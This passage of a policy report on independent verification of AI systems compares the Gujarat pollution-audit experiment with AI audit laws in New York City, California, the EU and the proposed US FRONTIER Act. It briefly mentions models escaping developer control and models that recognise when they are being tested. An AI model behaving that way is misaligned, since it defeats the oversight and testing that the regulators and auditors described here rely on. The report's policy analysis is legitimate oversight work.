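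Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the others, the control group, to hire and pay auditors as before. At the plants in the new arrangement:

- the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 that control plants reported paying on average;
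- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some control plants. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed compliance.

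The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned to, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others.

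The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which fits the rule for deterrence. Plants slightly over the limit faced closure warnings or disconnection from electricity less than 10% of the time, while those at more than ten times the limit faced them over 70% of the time. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little new to fear from accurate reports. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

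Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from no longer having plants pay their auditors. Reported pollution rose sharply when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped too. The researchers also argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing results. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

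An engineer can repeat a pollution reading a few days later with the same equipment. Repeating an AI audit is harder when the system has changed or the verifier relied on judgement, so an AI scheme might catch fewer false reports. In both kinds of audit, a low price can be a warning sign. Control plants paid less than a full set of readings would have cost, which suggests the auditors weren't taking them all. Similarly, a verifier who offers to check the 0.1% claim for $20,000 can't be paying $50 each for 2,995 labels, which would cost about $150,000.

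Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings, a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

California's SB 813 lets the assessed company pay its verifier. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fee must be a reasonable market rate and can't depend on the result. A related bill, AB 1405, excludes auditors whose financial interests are likely to impair their independence, according to CalMatters. These rules prevent crude bribery, but a company can still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency, as plants could in Gujarat. SB 813 also lists reasons to suspend a verifier, but it doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the verifier's work.

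*Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but expects it to add bureaucracy and delay. It also notes that an appointed private auditor may get less access than a public body would. The auditor can still have a conflict of interest if it sells the company other services.

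Refusing payment doesn't make a verifier fully independent either. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it needed OpenAI's data, premises and credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A central fund could have paid for the credits, but only a legal right of access would have removed the need for an invitation.

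## What current laws fix and what they leave to the verifier

A bill before the US Congress would give verifiers a legal right of access to the largest AI companies. The laws passed in New York City, California and the European Union settle other parts of a verification scheme, but none specifies how many tests a verifier must run.

| Law or bill | Objective | Criteria | Amount of evidence | Who judges the result |
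| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Show how a hiring tool treats different groups | A set ratio, with no pass mark | No minimum | Nobody. The employer publishes the figures |
| California, SB 53 | Developers manage catastrophic risks and disclose how | The developer's own framework | No outside check required | The developer, unless the state sues |
| California, SB 813 | Identify competent verifiers | The state must publish them by 2028 | Applicants propose their methods | A state agency |
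| California, AB 1405 | Compliance with whichever state law the audit concerns | Recognised standards, where any exist | No minimum | A registered auditor |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adequate accuracy, robustness and security | Levels "appropriate" to the system's purpose | No minimum | Usually the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), yearly audit | The developer follows its own safety framework | That framework | No minimum | A private auditor |
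| FRONTIER Act (proposed), ongoing assessment | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Methods that the verifier proposes and the government approves | A report at least every six months | A licensed verifier |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may use software that scores or ranks job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

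The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the percentage of that group the tool selects by the percentage it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the percentage of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

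The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city didn't adopt that threshold. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then explain why, and still give the group's size and selection rate. Because the rule uses a group's share instead of its size, it can exclude the wrong groups. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor may leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is plenty for a reliable rate. With 200 applicants, the auditor has to include a group of five. If the tool selects two of those five, one more selection would raise their rate from 40% to 60%.

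Auditors normally use records of real applicants. Several employers can pool their records in one audit, and an employer can rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling provides more cases, but a good overall ratio can hide a bad one at a single employer. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, which the city's rules don't define, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. If the test data describes invented applicants, they may differ from real ones.

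Few employers have published audits. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision and lets each employer judge whether its tool does. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing report means a violation or a tool the law doesn't cover.

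New York State's comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is weak evidence that employers were complying, since applicants may not know that software rejected them.

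Local Law 144 defines its measure more precisely than any other law in the table. But an employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its tool isn't covered, and the city rarely checks that decision.

### California's disclosure law

California twice considered requiring outside checks on developers of the most advanced AI. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required third-party audits, according to Lawfare. A mid-2025 version of the bill that followed, SB 53, included third-party assessments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the version Newsom signed that September did not. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's treatment of accountability as vague, partly because the law doesn't require independent audits.

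SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and any third-party involvement when it releases a new model. The developer therefore chooses both the criteria and the evidence, and the law doesn't require it to involve a third party.

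Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This worry is reasonable because a state official who had only a published summary would have had little chance of finding the flaws METR found in Anthropic's staff survey.

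*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but acting too late may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The report says California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort reports of AI incidents by urgency. It also recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Some contributors have since joined AI companies, including a writer who moved to Anthropic and an adviser who moved to OpenAI.

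### California's two laws on verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about verifiers. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 and sets up a voluntary scheme, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria.

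An applicant must describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. The law doesn't specify what would make them good enough. One applicant might propose testing the clinic's sorter on 299 urgent messages and another on 50, and the agency would have to decide whether both were acceptable. The agency must consider existing auditing standards and, where practicable, match them. Those standards mostly leave sample size to the auditor's judgment, so matching them wouldn't determine how many messages are enough.

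The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know which tests are feasible, but they would help write the rules for verifiers who may assess their employers. After designation, each IVO must report annually on its standards and methods. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if it describes what it removed and why.

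Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but they might because of how SB 813 treats lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The audit would help the company more if a judge or jury found it convincing, so the company has some reason to prefer a careful verifier to a lenient one.

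The second law, AB 1405, regulates "covered AI audits", which are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The clinic's own test of its 1% limit would count only if a state law required the clinic to control missed messages. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it.

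From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text, which deals with evidence in three places:

- When registering, an auditor must list the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.
- The audit must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".
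- The report must include the documentation needed to support its results. It must also disclose anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access.

The auditor has to keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone with the authority to see them could later find out whether the auditor tested 50 messages or 5,000. The report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

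Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their professional standards. If one breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. The agency oversees other auditors and can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to fix the problem.

Laura Bennett, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She predicted that a register without standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust, Citizen Portal reported. The law includes the phrase "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that some standards are missing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, but she welcomed the two laws as a first step.

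Bennett is right about the gap, but a register could help close it. The state will publish the procedures auditors submit, so customers and researchers can compare them before anyone has agreed on a standard. How useful this is depends on how much auditors redact as trade secrets.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, marking exams and triaging emergency patients. The developer must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The system must be accurate enough for that purpose, and the developer must state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

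A developer who sold the clinic's sorter in Europe would therefore have to choose a measure and a limit before testing. The Act wouldn't require the miss rate rather than overall accuracy, a limit of 1% rather than 5%, or 95% confidence.

For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, developers assess their own systems. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessment unless the developer has fully applied recognised standards. AI in a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that approval process. The sorter might therefore need an outside check if it is classed as a medical device, although the classification doesn't change its error rate.

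The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A developer who follows the official European standards can be presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act, so those standards could define a word like "appropriate" in terms a verifier can check. European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, which concerns a developer's procedures and not how often its system fails.

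The EU treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet the Act's requirements for the most capable of these models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test a model themselves and to have qualified outside evaluators test it too. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any. The second exception is realistic while few organisations can do this work, but it makes outside testing depend on how hard the company searches for evaluators.

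### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than any of these for the largest developers. It would require two kinds of check on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model plays one of a few roles, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

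The first check is a yearly audit of developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. A developer whose framework demands little could pass easily, but the bill limits this problem by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

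The second check applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its risk controls are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. The IVO would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to report any significant limits on its work. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Apollo at OpenAI has a legal right to such access.

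The IVO must decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would save 50 lives a year through better medical research but might cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is 10 lives a year and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 100 lives a year and the model fails. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure by counting disasters, so two competent IVOs could study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

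The bill regulates the verifier's methods. To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan covering its metrics and methods, and a new official in the Department of Commerce may approve the plan only if every part is adequate. The official can also set minimum requirements for assessments. A company would still choose its verifier, but it couldn't choose one whose plan the government had rejected.

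The official must also revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate controls, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives the IVO a reason to be strict, but a weak one if the only proof of failure is a disaster. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 1,000 each year, a careless IVO would have a 99% chance of going ten years without one. To catch a careless IVO earlier, the government would have to repeat some of the IVO's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

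An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the verification rules. It also says Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

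The bill is still a proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

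### One national rule or several state rules

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform standard would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. OpenAI said in September that it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, though it called California's laws a step in the right direction.

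The burden of a patchwork depends on how the rules differ. Suppose one state requires the sorter to miss at most 1% of urgent messages and another at most 0.5%. At 95% confidence, a vendor whose sorter gets 598 urgent messages right in a row satisfies both requirements. But if the two states define "urgent" differently, nurses have to label the messages twice, and the sorter might pass in one state and fail in the other. The industry's objection is strongest when definitions conflict. States could avoid much of this burden by accepting one another's audits. SB 813 already directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for substantially similar requirements.

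A single federal rule also ends the chance to learn from different rules. The Carnegie report expresses hope that California's experience will supply real-world evidence for federal policy, but gathering that evidence will be harder if Congress overrides the state's law within a year or two.

The required assessments could also start late. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have at least a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. If the department took all 180 days, the first assessments might not begin until a year and a half after the bill became law. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready, and wants some of the auditing provisions clarified.

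### Whether the law should fix the evidence

Legislators could also specify in law how much evidence verifiers must collect. Customers could then compare results directly, as firewall buyers can when every product follows the same protection profile. Companies would also gain less from looking for a lenient verifier, because every verifier would have to run the required tests.

But a legal requirement can become outdated. A law that required 299 test messages would suit only a 1% limit, and it would be useless against a model that recognises tests. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed the 2024 bill, which he thought did not keep pace with technological change. The newer laws allow for revision. California's agency must review its criteria regularly, and the FRONTIER Act would revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete.

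For failures that are common enough to count, a legislature can avoid choosing between these two approaches by specifying how strong the conclusion must be instead of which method to use. It could require a verifier to show, with 95% confidence, that a system misses at most 1% of urgent messages. One verifier might test 299 urgent messages and allow no misses, while another might use a betting method and stop when the evidence was strong enough. Their results would be comparable, and the legislature wouldn't have to amend the law when someone invented a better test. The law would need to define "urgent" and specify which patients the claim covers, because a verifier who could choose these could make the test easy.

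This approach doesn't work for the catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act addresses, because no feasible number of tests could show that their probability is low enough. A law can still require the verifier to publish what it examined, what the company refused to provide and which assumptions its conclusion depends on. The FRONTIER Act would require much of this in reports to the government. AB 1405 will require some of it from 2029, but only in a report to the audited company.
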